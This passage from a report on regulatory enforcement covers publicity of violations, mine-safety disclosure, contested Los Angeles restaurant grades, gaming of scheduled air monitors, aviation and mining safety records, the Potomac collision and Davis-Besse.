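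The policy also depends on local newspapers and unions, both of which have weakened. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that the releases worked better when local outlets covered them, and suggests that social media might partly replace that coverage.

How OSHA publicizes violations also depends on the administration. OSHA issued no press releases for about a month after President Trump first took office in 2017, then resumed with releases that stressed cooperation, according to ENR's *OSHA's First Trump-Era Press Releases Omit Sting For Employers*. OSHA's *News Releases* page shows that it was again announcing large fines in the summer of 2026, including one of $496,000 against a brick manufacturer in Pennsylvania. But it may have fewer cases to announce. A group of senators reported that OSHA did 20% fewer inspections in 2025 and issued 42% fewer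 fines for severe violations (Insurance Journal's *Senators Sound Alarm After New Data Shows Fewer OSHA Inspections, Fines* (2026)).

### Mine safety records in financial reports

Johnson studied violations that most people would never have heard about without a press release. A US mining law can be used to test whether publication matters when the information is already public. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal mine inspectorate, had put every mine's violations on its website since 2000, usually within a day of the inspection. Few people visited the site, which ranked 54,506th among American websites in 2015.

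After an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia in 2010, Congress added a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks and financial markets. Companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, now had to list their mines' serious violations in their quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector found an imminent danger at a mine, the company had to tell investors within four business days.

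*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to make these reports with mines whose owners did not. Violations and injuries both fell in the first group relative to the second. In their 2016 working paper, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, the relative declines were 11% for citations per inspection hour and 13% for injuries.

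Christensen and colleagues checked whether the gap arose because the disaster itself frightened large, well-known companies more than small private ones. They looked at 2006, when Congress passed another mine safety law after fatal accidents. That law applied to every mine, so if public anger affected the two groups differently, a gap should have opened then too. No gap opened, and the groups followed similar trends from 2000 until the new disclosure rule.

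Inspectors might also have gone easier on companies whose violations investors would now see, by recording serious violations as minor ones. If so, minor violations that companies did not have to report should have risen, but the researchers found no sign of this. The fall in injuries also suggests that safety really improved, because companies had to report violations and deaths to investors but not ordinary injuries. A mine that only wanted its financial report to look better could have concentrated on the violations that inspectors wrote up.

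Coal mines subject to the rule produced less per hour of work, which raised their labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. This supports the view that safety practices underground really changed, because better paperwork alone would probably not have slowed production so much.

Investors seem to be part of the explanation. When a company reported an imminent danger at one of its mines, its share price fell by an average of 0.41%, or about $20 million for a company worth $5 billion. The median fall was half that, so a few large drops raised the average. Mutual funds also sold shares in these companies, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment. Share prices reacted more to violations that companies reported to investors than to those that appeared only on the MSHA website.

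Managers may have improved safety for reasons other than falling share prices. Executives may have disliked seeing violations in a document they had to approve, or they may not have followed their own mines' records before. Christensen and colleagues settled on the broader explanation that the reports made people more aware of safety problems.

### The dispute over restaurant grades in Los Angeles

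In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county government voted to make restaurants display the result of their latest hygiene inspection as a letter grade in the window. The rule took effect in January 1998, although cities within the county could delay it or opt out.

Jin and Leslie reported in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that inspection scores rose by about 5% after restaurants' hygiene grades were published. Customers also began to respond to hygiene. An A grade brought in about 5% more revenue than a B, whereas scores had made no difference to revenue before. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

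The hospital figures seemed to rule out the possibility that scores had risen simply because inspectors, knowing that a B would cost a restaurant money, had become more generous. More generous scoring could raise the grades, but it would not reduce hospital admissions.

Jin and Leslie also found that grades worked nearly as well in cities where display was voluntary. This fits Grossman's argument that firms disclose good results without being forced, but restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory soon.

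The 20% figure became one of the most influential results in research on disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, adopted restaurant grades after the paper appeared. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that in 61% of the debates they identified, officials or commentators had cited the fall in illness.

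Ho and colleagues began to doubt the figure while designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and surrounding King County. They had planned to count hospital admissions, but the numbers varied so much from year to year that even a 20% fall would have been hard to detect. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they collected admissions data from 1983 to 2009, whereas Jin and Leslie had used only 1995 to 1999.

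The longer record showed that Southern California had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, which peaked in 1994. Admissions in Los Angeles fell from then on, and Jin and Leslie's data started just after the peak. They compared Los Angeles mainly with the rest of California, including the north, which had no such outbreak. The end of the outbreak therefore probably caused some of the fall in admissions that they credited to restaurant grades.

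Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the other counties of Southern California, none of which had changed its restaurant grading. In the version they later published, the method gives a fall of 24% to 27% in Los Angeles and about 27% in the other counties. This seriously undermines the original claim, because a method that gives the same fall without the policy cannot show that the policy worked.

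They also found a mistake in how the original calculation used a second comparison. Jin and Leslie had tried to allow for general changes in hospital use by looking at other digestive disorders, such as appendicitis and ulcers. The intended estimate was

effect of grades = (change in food-related admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere)

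But outside Los Angeles, food-related admissions were falling while other digestive admissions rose, and their model assumed that both followed the same trend. Correcting this reduces the estimated fall in food-related admissions in Los Angeles to 14% to 18%, slightly less than the 19% to 20% fall that the corrected model estimates for the counties without grades.

In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They agreed that the corrected model was more trustworthy and accepted that the fall was insignificant when compared with the rest of Southern California alone. They suggested that the grades might also have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties, which would make those counties a poor comparison.

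Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, gave strong reasons to doubt the suggestion, although it is reasonable in principle, since OSHA's press releases affected workplaces 50 kilometres away. The grades would have had to protect ten counties covering more than 55,000 square miles, and work equally well everywhere within three months, when inspectors had not yet visited most of the 20,000 or so restaurants in Los Angeles itself. If the grades had affected neighbouring counties, the original study's comparisons would also have been wrong.

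The salmonella explanation does not depend on such a coincidence. Investigators had traced much of the outbreak to a single ranch that produced about 4.5 million eggs in six months. California responded with egg pasteurisation at the ranch, salmonella testing and vaccination of hens, which would have reduced illness across the region regardless of restaurant grades. When Handan-Nader and Ho added just two earlier years of data to Jin and Leslie's test, it no longer showed Los Angeles following the same trend as the rest of California before the grades began.

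The Seattle trial, which Handan-Nader and Ho cite, found no evidence that grades improved health. It had an 85% chance of detecting a 20% fall in illness, so it could easily have missed a fall of 5%. Together with the reanalysis, though, the trial leaves little reason to believe the original figure.

Ho and colleagues did not challenge the findings on scores and revenue. Diners probably did prefer restaurants with better grades, so restaurants had a reason to seek them. But without the hospital evidence, nobody can tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens rather than more lenient inspectors. Even a real improvement in hygiene might not have prevented much illness if the contamination came from eggs that were infected before restaurants bought them.

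### Dirtier air on unmonitored days

Restaurant owners in Los Angeles did not know when an inspector would arrive, but air pollution monitors in many American counties have run on a public schedule. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for fine particles in outdoor air, and local agencies measure the particles by drawing air through a filter that a technician has to collect. To save money, the EPA let many sites sample only once every six days, and it published the dates for the whole country a year in advance.

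Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to measure pollution on the five days between scheduled samples. A NASA satellite passes over each area at about 10:30 every morning and estimates how many particles are in the air from how they scatter and absorb sunlight. Zou compared 13 years of these readings around 1,193 monitoring sites. Air was 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. Pollution was similar across the five unmonitored days and dropped only on the day of the sample.

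Weather and traffic do not follow a six-day cycle, so the calendar is close to random. Zou also found no gap where nobody had a reason to create one, either at sites that sampled every day or around monitors for pollutants with no legal limit. The gap disappeared where an agency permanently closed a six-day monitor, even though the EPA's calendar still marked the same days. Pollution rose on the former monitoring days and barely changed on the others, so polluters had apparently been cutting emissions for one day rather than moving them to the next.

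The gap was much larger than 1.6% when a county was at risk of breaking the limits. A county that breaks them faces stricter permits for its factories and can lose federal money for roads. When a county's particle level in the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the gap exceeded 7%. When the air had recently been clean, there was almost no gap.

Suppose that the monitors in such a county report an average of 14.5 micrograms, just within the limit, and that ground-level pollution is 7% higher on the other five days. The true average is

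14.5 × (1 + 5 × 1.07) ÷ 6 ≈ 15.3

so the county is over the limit without appearing to be.

No single factory could easily organise this, because the EPA judges the whole county and most counties have many sources of pollution. Zou found evidence that local governments helped. Many of them issue public warnings when they expect bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy, and they were 10% more likely to do so on a monitoring day. That difference accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he studied, so warnings cannot explain the whole gap.

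Industry may account for some of the rest. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product factories, which usually run well below full capacity and can slow down for a day. Slowing down would be much harder for power stations, which often run around the clock. This is weaker evidence than the satellite comparison, because those counties may differ in other ways.

Lazear's model predicts this behaviour whenever inspectors announce a check on something people can change quickly. Volkswagen, for example, programmed cars to run cleanly during emissions tests. At sites that took samples every third day, Zou found no clear gap overall between monitored and unmonitored days, but did find one at those far from any daily monitor. Checking more often seems to have made the schedule harder to exploit.

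### The inspector general's report

The EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, returned to the problem in September 2025 with its *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring*. The evaluation covers newer data, from 2014 to 2020, and uses estimates of ground-level pollution that combine satellite readings with weather and monitor data. Pollution was about 9% higher on days when monitors on a three-day schedule were off, and about 4% higher when monitors that should have run every day were off. The results for the six-day schedule, where Zou had found his effect, were inconclusive.

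In separate tests of each site, 151 of the 423 sites that did not sample every day had significantly dirtier air when their monitors were off, and only 17 had significantly dirtier air when they were on. Among sites that sampled every day, the corresponding counts were nearly equal, at 22 and 24. Counting the pollution that monitors missed would have put 31 sites over the current legal limit for fine particles.

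The contrast between the two kinds of site is consistent with people exploiting the schedule. But the method was much cruder than Zou's. It did not adjust for weather or season, or exclude wildfires, which can raise pollution sharply for a few days. All the sites on a given schedule follow the same national calendar, so heavy smoke on a few unmonitored days could make many of them look suspicious. The inspector general acknowledged that wildfires could have distorted the results and did not accuse any particular site of cheating. The EPA said its own analysis did not support the findings, but did not share that analysis with the investigators.

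The 4% gap at daily monitors raises a different concern, that an agency could schedule maintenance for days when it expects bad air. These monitors have no scheduled days off, so they miss a day only when something breaks or the local agency turns them off. The inspector general found no proof that any agency had timed maintenance this way, but the EPA would have trouble noticing. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's monitoring agency, EPA staff examined about 20 data points in detail. The agency would have submitted roughly 446,000 for fine particles alone over the three years such an audit covers.

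The EPA stopped publishing the schedule in December 2024 and promised a tool to flag suspicious sites by the end of January 2026. Hiding the schedule from factories is sensible, but state and local agencies still receive it because their staff collect the filters. If Zou is right that local governments took part, the people with the strongest reason to avoid a bad result still know the dates.

Replacing the filters with monitors that run continuously would be a better solution. Each now costs about $22,500 a year, compared with $41,200 for a filter-based monitor. By 2023 only 20% of sites still sampled intermittently, down from 58% in 2014. Even continuous monitoring can fail if the polluter sees the readings first. Texas officials gave one company data from a nearby monitor every five minutes, and the company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions and keep the readings down. Oklahoma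 gave the same company similar access and withdrew it after a complaint.

### When publication works

Publishing violations gives a company more reason to follow the rules only if someone who reads about them can do something the company dislikes. The number of readers seems to matter less. Few people read a mining company's quarterly report, but those who do can sell its shares. OSHA's press releases reached anyone with a local newspaper, yet they changed employers' behaviour only where workers had enough bargaining power to use them. A regulator should therefore publish violations where the people with power over the company already look. Posting them on a government website may achieve very little.

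Publicity also pushes companies to improve whatever the regulator publishes, which may be easier than improving safety itself. A restaurant can get a better grade from a lenient inspector, and a county can get a better pollution reading by cutting emissions for a day. To find out whether people are safer, researchers need a measure that the company has no reason to manipulate. Injuries were such a measure in the mining study, because companies did not have to report them to investors, and satellite readings were one for air pollution. Hospital admissions were also a suitable measure in Los Angeles, but Jin and Leslie compared them with admissions in the wrong places.

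Regulators can make manipulation harder by publishing inspectors' findings and keeping the date of the next check secret. If a company can switch something on and off, the regulator also needs measurements from days when the company thinks it isn't being monitored.

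## The long accident records of aviation and mining

Disasters are too rare to study over just a few years, but aviation and mining have records of deaths going back many decades, and inspectors were at work throughout. Flying in particular has become far safer. It is much harder to establish how much of the improvement came from inspection, because so much else changed over the same years.

### Half a century of safer flying

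Arnold Barnett, an MIT professor who specialises in aviation safety, measures deaths per passenger boarding, which gives the chance that someone with a boarding pass will die on the flight. He and Jan Reig Torra updated his figures in a 2024 paper, and MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* lists the results:

| Period | Passenger boardings for each death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
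| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk has fallen by about 7% a year, which halves it roughly every decade.

Single years are a poor guide to the trend. In 2017, accidents killed seven of the four billion passengers on scheduled flights (Barnett, 2019, in *Airline Safety*). That is one death for every 570 million passengers, about one-fortieth of the average rate for the next five years. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, counted one fatal accident in 2023, seven in 2024 and eight in 2025. Deaths on board rose from 244 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, and IATA (2026) attributes over 77% of the 2025 deaths to two crashes, one in India and one near Washington.

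ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, counts a different set of flights. In *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*, it reports that fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, and calls this the year's strongest improvement. But even if the underlying risk had not changed, 14 accidents would split at least that unevenly between the two years about 18% of the time by chance. IATA's rise from seven to eight is even weaker evidence of a change in risk. Five-year averages are more informative. On IATA's figures, airlines had one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

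### Too many explanations

Several changes may have made flying safer. Engines fail much less often than they did in the 1960s, pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators, and controllers have better radar. Regulators certify new designs, investigators study crashes, and airlines collect reports of near misses. Long experience with designs that change slowly, which is Downer's explanation, may also have contributed. Barnett credits a mixture of technology, training and the work of American regulators and investigators, but he does not try to separate their effects in his paper.

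It may not be possible to completely separate the effects of technology, disasters, laws and inspections on safety. After an airliner and a small plane collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots of a coming collision. Engineers invented this equipment, and inspectors check that it works. Without any one of these four factors, the equipment would probably have saved fewer lives.

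Comparing countries helps a little in separating the effect of regulation from other causes of safer flying. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by safety record, and in 2018–2022 passengers in the worst group were 36.5 times as likely to die as those in the best. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same aircraft, so better aircraft cannot fully explain the gap. But the countries with the safest airlines also tend to be richer, with better airports, better-trained crews and stronger regulators. Sorting countries by their safety records also guarantees some gap between the groups.

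In 2025, airlines on the register of IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights, against 2.55 for other airlines. The audit may account for some of that gap, but well-run airlines also find it easier to pass. Propeller-driven turboprops had about four times the accident rate of jets, so if unaudited airlines fly more turboprops, they would have a higher accident rate even if the audit had no effect.

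### How aviation learns from accidents and near misses

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. It does not write aviation rules or run air traffic control, so it can criticise the FAA, which does both, without criticising itself. It publishes what it believes caused each accident and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them.

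Investigators rely heavily on flight recorders, which store cockpit sound and data from the aircraft's instruments. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Reagan National Airport, killing everyone on both aircraft, 67 people in all. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller had told the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet. The helicopter's recorder showed that someone on board had pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds, which blocked most of the instruction. The controller could not have known this, and none of the crew survived to explain it.

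Many countries make poor use of evidence from accidents. IATA found that governments had completed only 63% of the required reports on aviation accidents between 2019 and 2023, and 19% in Africa.

Near misses are far more common than crashes, but often only the people involved know about them. Since 1976 NASA has therefore run a confidential reporting system for American aviation. A pilot or controller describes what went wrong, and NASA removes the names before sharing the report. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, even if it learns of the breach another way. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Airlines and air traffic control have similar programmes.

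Suppose a helicopter pilot drifts 100 feet too high and passes close to a jet whose crew never notices. If reports were public and led to punishment, the pilot would have good reason to keep quiet. With confidentiality and immunity, the pilot loses only the few minutes it takes to report. The FAA gives up the chance to punish an honest mistake, but it probably would never have heard about the mistake otherwise. OSHA's press releases differ because they announce violations that its inspectors have already found.

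Pilots may stay silent even when they have immunity. Research cited by the NTSB found that they also fail to report because it takes effort or they doubt anything will change. In the year before the Potomac collision, pilots in the helicopter's brigade filed no hazard reports, although they told investigators they felt free to raise safety concerns.

Confidentiality also keeps some safety information from the public. NASA publishes anonymised reports, but many of the reports that pilots send to their airlines stay within programmes shared by the airlines and the FAA. Passengers cannot use these to find out which airports have the most close calls, and journalists cannot ask why nobody has acted. The officials who receive the reports therefore face little outside pressure to act on them.

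### The warnings before the Potomac collision

The helicopter was flying along Route 4, a charted path down the river that passed under the approach to one of the airport's runways. A helicopter over the east bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a landing jet. The NTSB published its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a year after the crash. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy presented the report's analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), which contains a long list of warnings.

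Between February 2020 and October 2024, pilots filed 85 confidential reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport. Radar data showed helicopters on two of the routes coming within 500 feet of an aeroplane 5.6 times a month. An automated FAA system recorded helicopters and aeroplanes within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. Most of those encounters were probably not near misses, but they showed how heavily the airport relied on pilots to see and avoid each other.

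Between June 2022 and May 2025, the automated system also produced 874 reports of possible risks in the area. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. They mostly checked whether somebody had broken a rule, but a helicopter could follow the published route and still pass dangerously close to a jet.

After a near collision at almost the same spot in 2013, a group of controllers at the airport proposed moving or eliminating that section of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years, but FAA managers did not adopt it. The controllers also asked the FAA to mark the danger areas as "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, and the agency refused, partly because it used that term for places on the ground. FAA rules required a review of the helicopter routes every year, but the agency could not produce records of any for the Washington area.

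The FAA closed the route only after the collision, removing the section from its charts six weeks later, on 14 March 2025. The NTSB's summary of its investigation, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, includes the FAA's failure to act on earlier recommendations in the probable cause.

Near-miss reporting had supplied the warnings, but the FAA's system for deciding what to do with them failed. Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were, because investigators searched the files for signs of a collision they knew had happened, and the files for other busy airports may contain similar signs even though no crash followed. But this objection is weak here, because the controllers had identified the place and the danger years in advance.

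One reason may be that the FAA both runs air traffic control and houses the office that checks the controllers' safety management. Some staff told the NTSB that they feared retaliation for raising problems, and one specialist would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final. The FAA also repeatedly failed to provide information the NTSB had requested.

Information also failed to reach people who could have used it. The Army did not take part in the programme that pools airline safety data, and helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had set off collision alarms in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. The NTSB now wants the FAA to notify everyone involved in a close encounter and to publish a database of such encounters. The FAA could do this using radar and other position data rather than pilots' confidential reports, so publication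 need not discourage pilots from reporting their mistakes.

Change has been slow even after the crash. The NTSB found in a simulation that equipment displaying nearby traffic would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, compared with about 20 seconds for the equipment they had. Congressional negotiators did not agree to require the traffic display equipment on civilian aircraft until November 2026, and they had not settled the rules for military aircraft (Funk, 2026, *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*). The Army had planned to resume training flights near the airport in December, but it postponed them after objections from lawmakers and the NTSB and is now aiming for January (AVweb, *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*).

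### Four inspections a year

American mines provide a more direct test of routine inspection because the law sets a minimum frequency. MSHA, the federal mine inspectorate, must inspect every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. The frequency is public, but inspectors vary the month and their route through the mine. When they find a violation, they set a deadline for fixing it. Between 2004 and 2009, more than half of those deadlines were within a day.

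Kniesner and Leeth (2004), in *Data Mining Mining Data*, looked for an effect of MSHA's enforcement on injuries in underground coal mines. MSHA visits these mines every quarter, so rare inspections could not explain a weak effect. Defenders of regulation could offer that explanation for earlier studies of factories, which had often found little benefit from inspections. Kniesner and Leeth tried more than 200 versions of their statistical model, including some deliberately biased in MSHA's favour, and most showed no significant effect. Using the result most favourable to MSHA, they calculated that moving a quarter of the enforcement budget to programmes such as heart disease screening or workplace defibrillators would save miners almost 700,000 years of life on balance.

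Gmeiner and Gmeiner (2022), in *Regulation Enforcement*, reached a very different conclusion by studying a sudden change in mine inspections. MSHA had not been completing all the inspections the law required, and in October 2007 it announced a "100 Percent Plan" to do so. It added nearly 190,000 hours of inspectors' overtime in a year and moved some inspectors to the areas that needed them most. Gmeiner and Gmeiner compared mines whose local MSHA office had increased inspections by more than the median with mines under other offices.

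They estimated the trend in accidents before the plan and how much it changed afterwards. At surface mines with the larger increases, accidents fell by an extra 0.073 per quarter with each year that passed. Over two years the fall comes to

2 × 0.073 = 0.146 accidents per quarter

or 42% of the 0.348 that these mines had averaged just before the plan. The same calculation for underground mines gives a fall of 22%. Mines under the other offices showed no significant change in trend. MSHA had also raised its fines steeply in April 2007, and this had no detectable effect on accidents, although Gmeiner and Gmeiner cite another study that found an effect from the very large fines for the worst violations.

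The underground result is shaky. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 39%, and the simple averages show accidents falling less at underground mines with larger increases in inspections (about 9%) than at the rest (about 12%). Gmeiner and Gmeiner explain that the other mines were already improving before the plan, while the mines with more inspections began to improve only afterwards. That may be right, but it means the two groups had different trends before the plan, which weakens the comparison.

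The increase in underground inspections was also small, at 11% compared with the months just before the plan, when inspections had dipped, and only about 4% compared with 2004 to early 2007. It seems unlikely that so few extra inspections prevented a fifth of all accidents. The Crandall Canyon mine disaster in Utah, which killed nine people in August 2007, may also have made some operators more careful. The surface result is more convincing, because inspections rose by 41% and the confidence interval runs from about 19% to 64%.

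### Why the mining studies disagree

The two studies partly measured different things. An inspection can make a mine safer because the hazards the inspector finds get corrected, and the prospect of an inspection can deter violations. Kniesner and Leeth studied mines that all expected a visit every quarter, so deterrence was probably similar across them and would be hard to detect. Gmeiner and Gmeiner studied a change in the expected number of visits. In earlier drafts they also estimated the corrective effect of past violations and found it small and short-lived, which fits the older study. But they could not rule out that some of the improvement after 2007 came from inspectors finding and correcting more hazards.

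Kniesner and Leeth's result is therefore weak evidence against having mine inspectors at all. Every mine in their study was inspected, so they could not observe what happens when inspectors stop coming. Their 200 models also reused the same data, which makes them much less persuasive than 200 separate studies, and a real but modest benefit can produce a statistically insignificant estimate. Their question about cost still matters. Gmeiner and Gmeiner estimated that an extra surface inspection was worthwhile if it cost less than about $30,000 in 1990 dollars, but they could not find out what MSHA spent on one.

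### What a falling trend can show

Suppose a country sets up an airline inspectorate that permanently cuts the risk of death by 10%, while better technology and training reduce the risk by 7% a year. After ten years the risk will be

0.9 × 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.44

of what it was, a fall of 56%. Someone who compared only the beginning and the end would credit the inspectors with all of it, although the risk would have fallen by 52% without them.

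Researchers need a natural experiment to separate the two. MSHA's local offices provided a rough one for inspection, as the rule on mine-safety disclosures did for publicity. The worldwide record of airline safety doesn't provide one, because aircraft, training and regulation improved together, often because of one another. The fall in deaths is compatible with inspection having saved a great many lives or rather few.

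## Accidents and frauds that inspection missed

An investigation of a single failure can show what inspectors saw, what they overlooked and why, whereas death rates across an industry cannot show what inspectors contributed. Investigators have documented four failures in unusual detail, all involving companies that had passed their official checks: a corroded nuclear reactor in Ohio, two crashes of a new Boeing airliner model, breast implants filled with unapproved silicone, and diesel cars that ran cleanly only during tests.

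### Davis-Besse: a leak within the limit

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant were repairing a cracked tube in the lid of the reactor vessel when the tube tipped sideways. Boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten away the steel that should have held it upright, leaving a hole the size of a pineapple through about six inches of carbon steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick, which was not designed to hold pressure, still kept the water in. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The workers found the hole by chance, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the NRC's own review.

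NRC rules allowed no leakage through the reactor vessel, and an operator who found any had to shut the plant down within 36 hours. But the rules also allowed up to one gallon a minute of leakage from unidentified sources in the cooling system, so a leak in the vessel's lid could continue for years if nobody traced it.

In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), GAO, the audit office of Congress, reconstructed how that happened. Until mid-1998 the plant lost about 0.06 gallons a minute or less to unidentified leaks. The rate then rose to as much as 0.8, mostly because of a faulty valve, and the increase hid the leak in the lid. After the owner, FirstEnergy, repaired the valve in 1999, the rate settled between 0.15 and 0.25. That was at least two and a half times the old level but no more than a quarter of the limit, so the NRC did not press the matter, and its inspectors reported that the repair was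 effective.

There were plenty of other signs:

- Staff had seldom needed to clean boric acid off the building's air coolers before 1998. They cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001.
- Filters on the radiation monitors normally lasted a month. Between 1998 and 2002, boric acid clogged the monitors hundreds of times.
- The filters also collected rust particles, which suggested that steel was corroding somewhere. NRC inspectors noted this in 1999 and described it as a distraction to the plant's staff.
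- In 2000 a FirstEnergy official said he had shown a resident inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid itself.

The inspector did not remember the photographs, but he told GAO that he would not have thought them important at the time. He would have assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the lid before restarting the reactor. FirstEnergy recorded that it had, but it never finished the job. Power warned about this kind of paperwork, and an inspector could have found that the record was wrong by looking at the lid.

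The NRC had known since at least 1979 that boric acid could corrode reactor parts, and had written to operators about it in 1988. The regional inspector who oversaw the work on the lid in 2000 had not heard of those letters. The region was also short of staff and was concentrating on plants with worse reputations than Davis-Besse, which counted as a good performer and received only green ratings under the new Reactor Oversight Process. Inspectors' reports had mentioned the leakage, acid and rust until April 2000, when that process restricted the reports to issues of more than minor significance.

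The NRC nearly found the damage a few months earlier. In August 2001, after dangerous cracks were found in the tubes of another plant's reactor lid, the agency asked operators of similar reactors to check theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but agreed to a mid-February shutdown instead. GAO's consultants found that the NRC had underestimated the risk of waiting, and that even the NRC's own estimate was above the level it normally accepted.

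ENR reported that the NRC's inspector general concluded the staff had agreed to the delay largely because of what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003) replied as chairman that the commissioners unanimously accepted one of the inspector general's five findings in part and considered the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". According to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014), FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million and admitted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to win the delay. A jury convicted two men and acquitted a third.

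No radiation escaped. The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. The NRC preliminarily estimated that the lid would have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

### What the NRC changed, and what it is changing back

The NRC's review team made 51 recommendations, and senior managers accepted all but two (NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*). The agency ordered operators to look for cracks in reactor lids before the lids leaked. It trained inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion, set up an office to spread news of problems from one plant to others, and began to track whether each site had its resident inspectors in place at least 90% of the time.

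GAO wanted the NRC to also look for early signs that an operator was becoming careless. The NRC objected that this would involve it in managing the plants. It later moved towards GAO's view and added checks on "safety culture", meaning whether an organisation gives safety problems the attention they deserve.

In 2010, one of the new reactor lid inspections required by the NRC found cracks in the tubes of Davis-Besse's replacement lid. The NRC believes that without the inspection, the damage could have developed as it had before 2002.

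Operators must still inspect their reactor lids, but the 2026 cuts in NRC inspection affect several of the other lessons from Davis-Besse. King proposed fewer hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, citing inspectors' survey answers and the industry's good performance. He acknowledged that the whole plan had drawbacks, including that inspectors might miss some hidden faults and be slower to notice a plant's decline. The head of the NRC region that oversees Davis-Besse declined to concur. Crowell revealed part of a dissent by NRC staff, who warned that raising the threshold for findings while abolishing the team inspection of corrective action programmes could let small problems grow unnoticed. The Commission kept a smaller version of that inspection. Herrera conveyed the Commission's order that regional inspectors receive regular refresher training, which would address one of the weaknesses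 of 2002.

Davis-Besse makes the higher threshold the most worrying change, because for years the signs of the leak there looked like the kind of fault that now counts as minor. Seven resident inspector offices also fell below the 90% staffing target in 2025, although the NRC said this was better than in earlier years. The NRC found only issues of very low safety significance at Davis-Besse in 2025, but this is only partly reassuring because the plant also had an all-green record while its reactor lid was corroding.

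### The Boeing 737 MAX: a design the regulator did not fully understand

Inspectors at Davis-Besse had the evidence in front of them, but much of the evidence about the Boeing 737 MAX stayed inside the company. The FAA must find that a new airliner meets its safety rules before the plane can carry passengers, but the agency leaves much of the work to delegated certification, in which the manufacturer's own staff make some of those findings. Boeing had about 1,500 employees doing this. The FAA office that supervised them had 47 staff, according to World of Aviation.

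The FAA has good reasons to delegate to manufacturers' staff. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than any official could, and airliners became extremely safe while the FAA did so. But delegation works only if those employees are free to contradict their employer and the FAA decides the most safety-critical questions itself.

Boeing designed the MAX as an update of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. Larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. MCAS originally acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail much further each time, and made it depend on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

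Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" on the FAA's severity scale, two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds. One of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Because of the "major" rating, the FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures did not apply to MCAS, so Boeing could use one sensor. Calculations based on that rating could not show the real danger.

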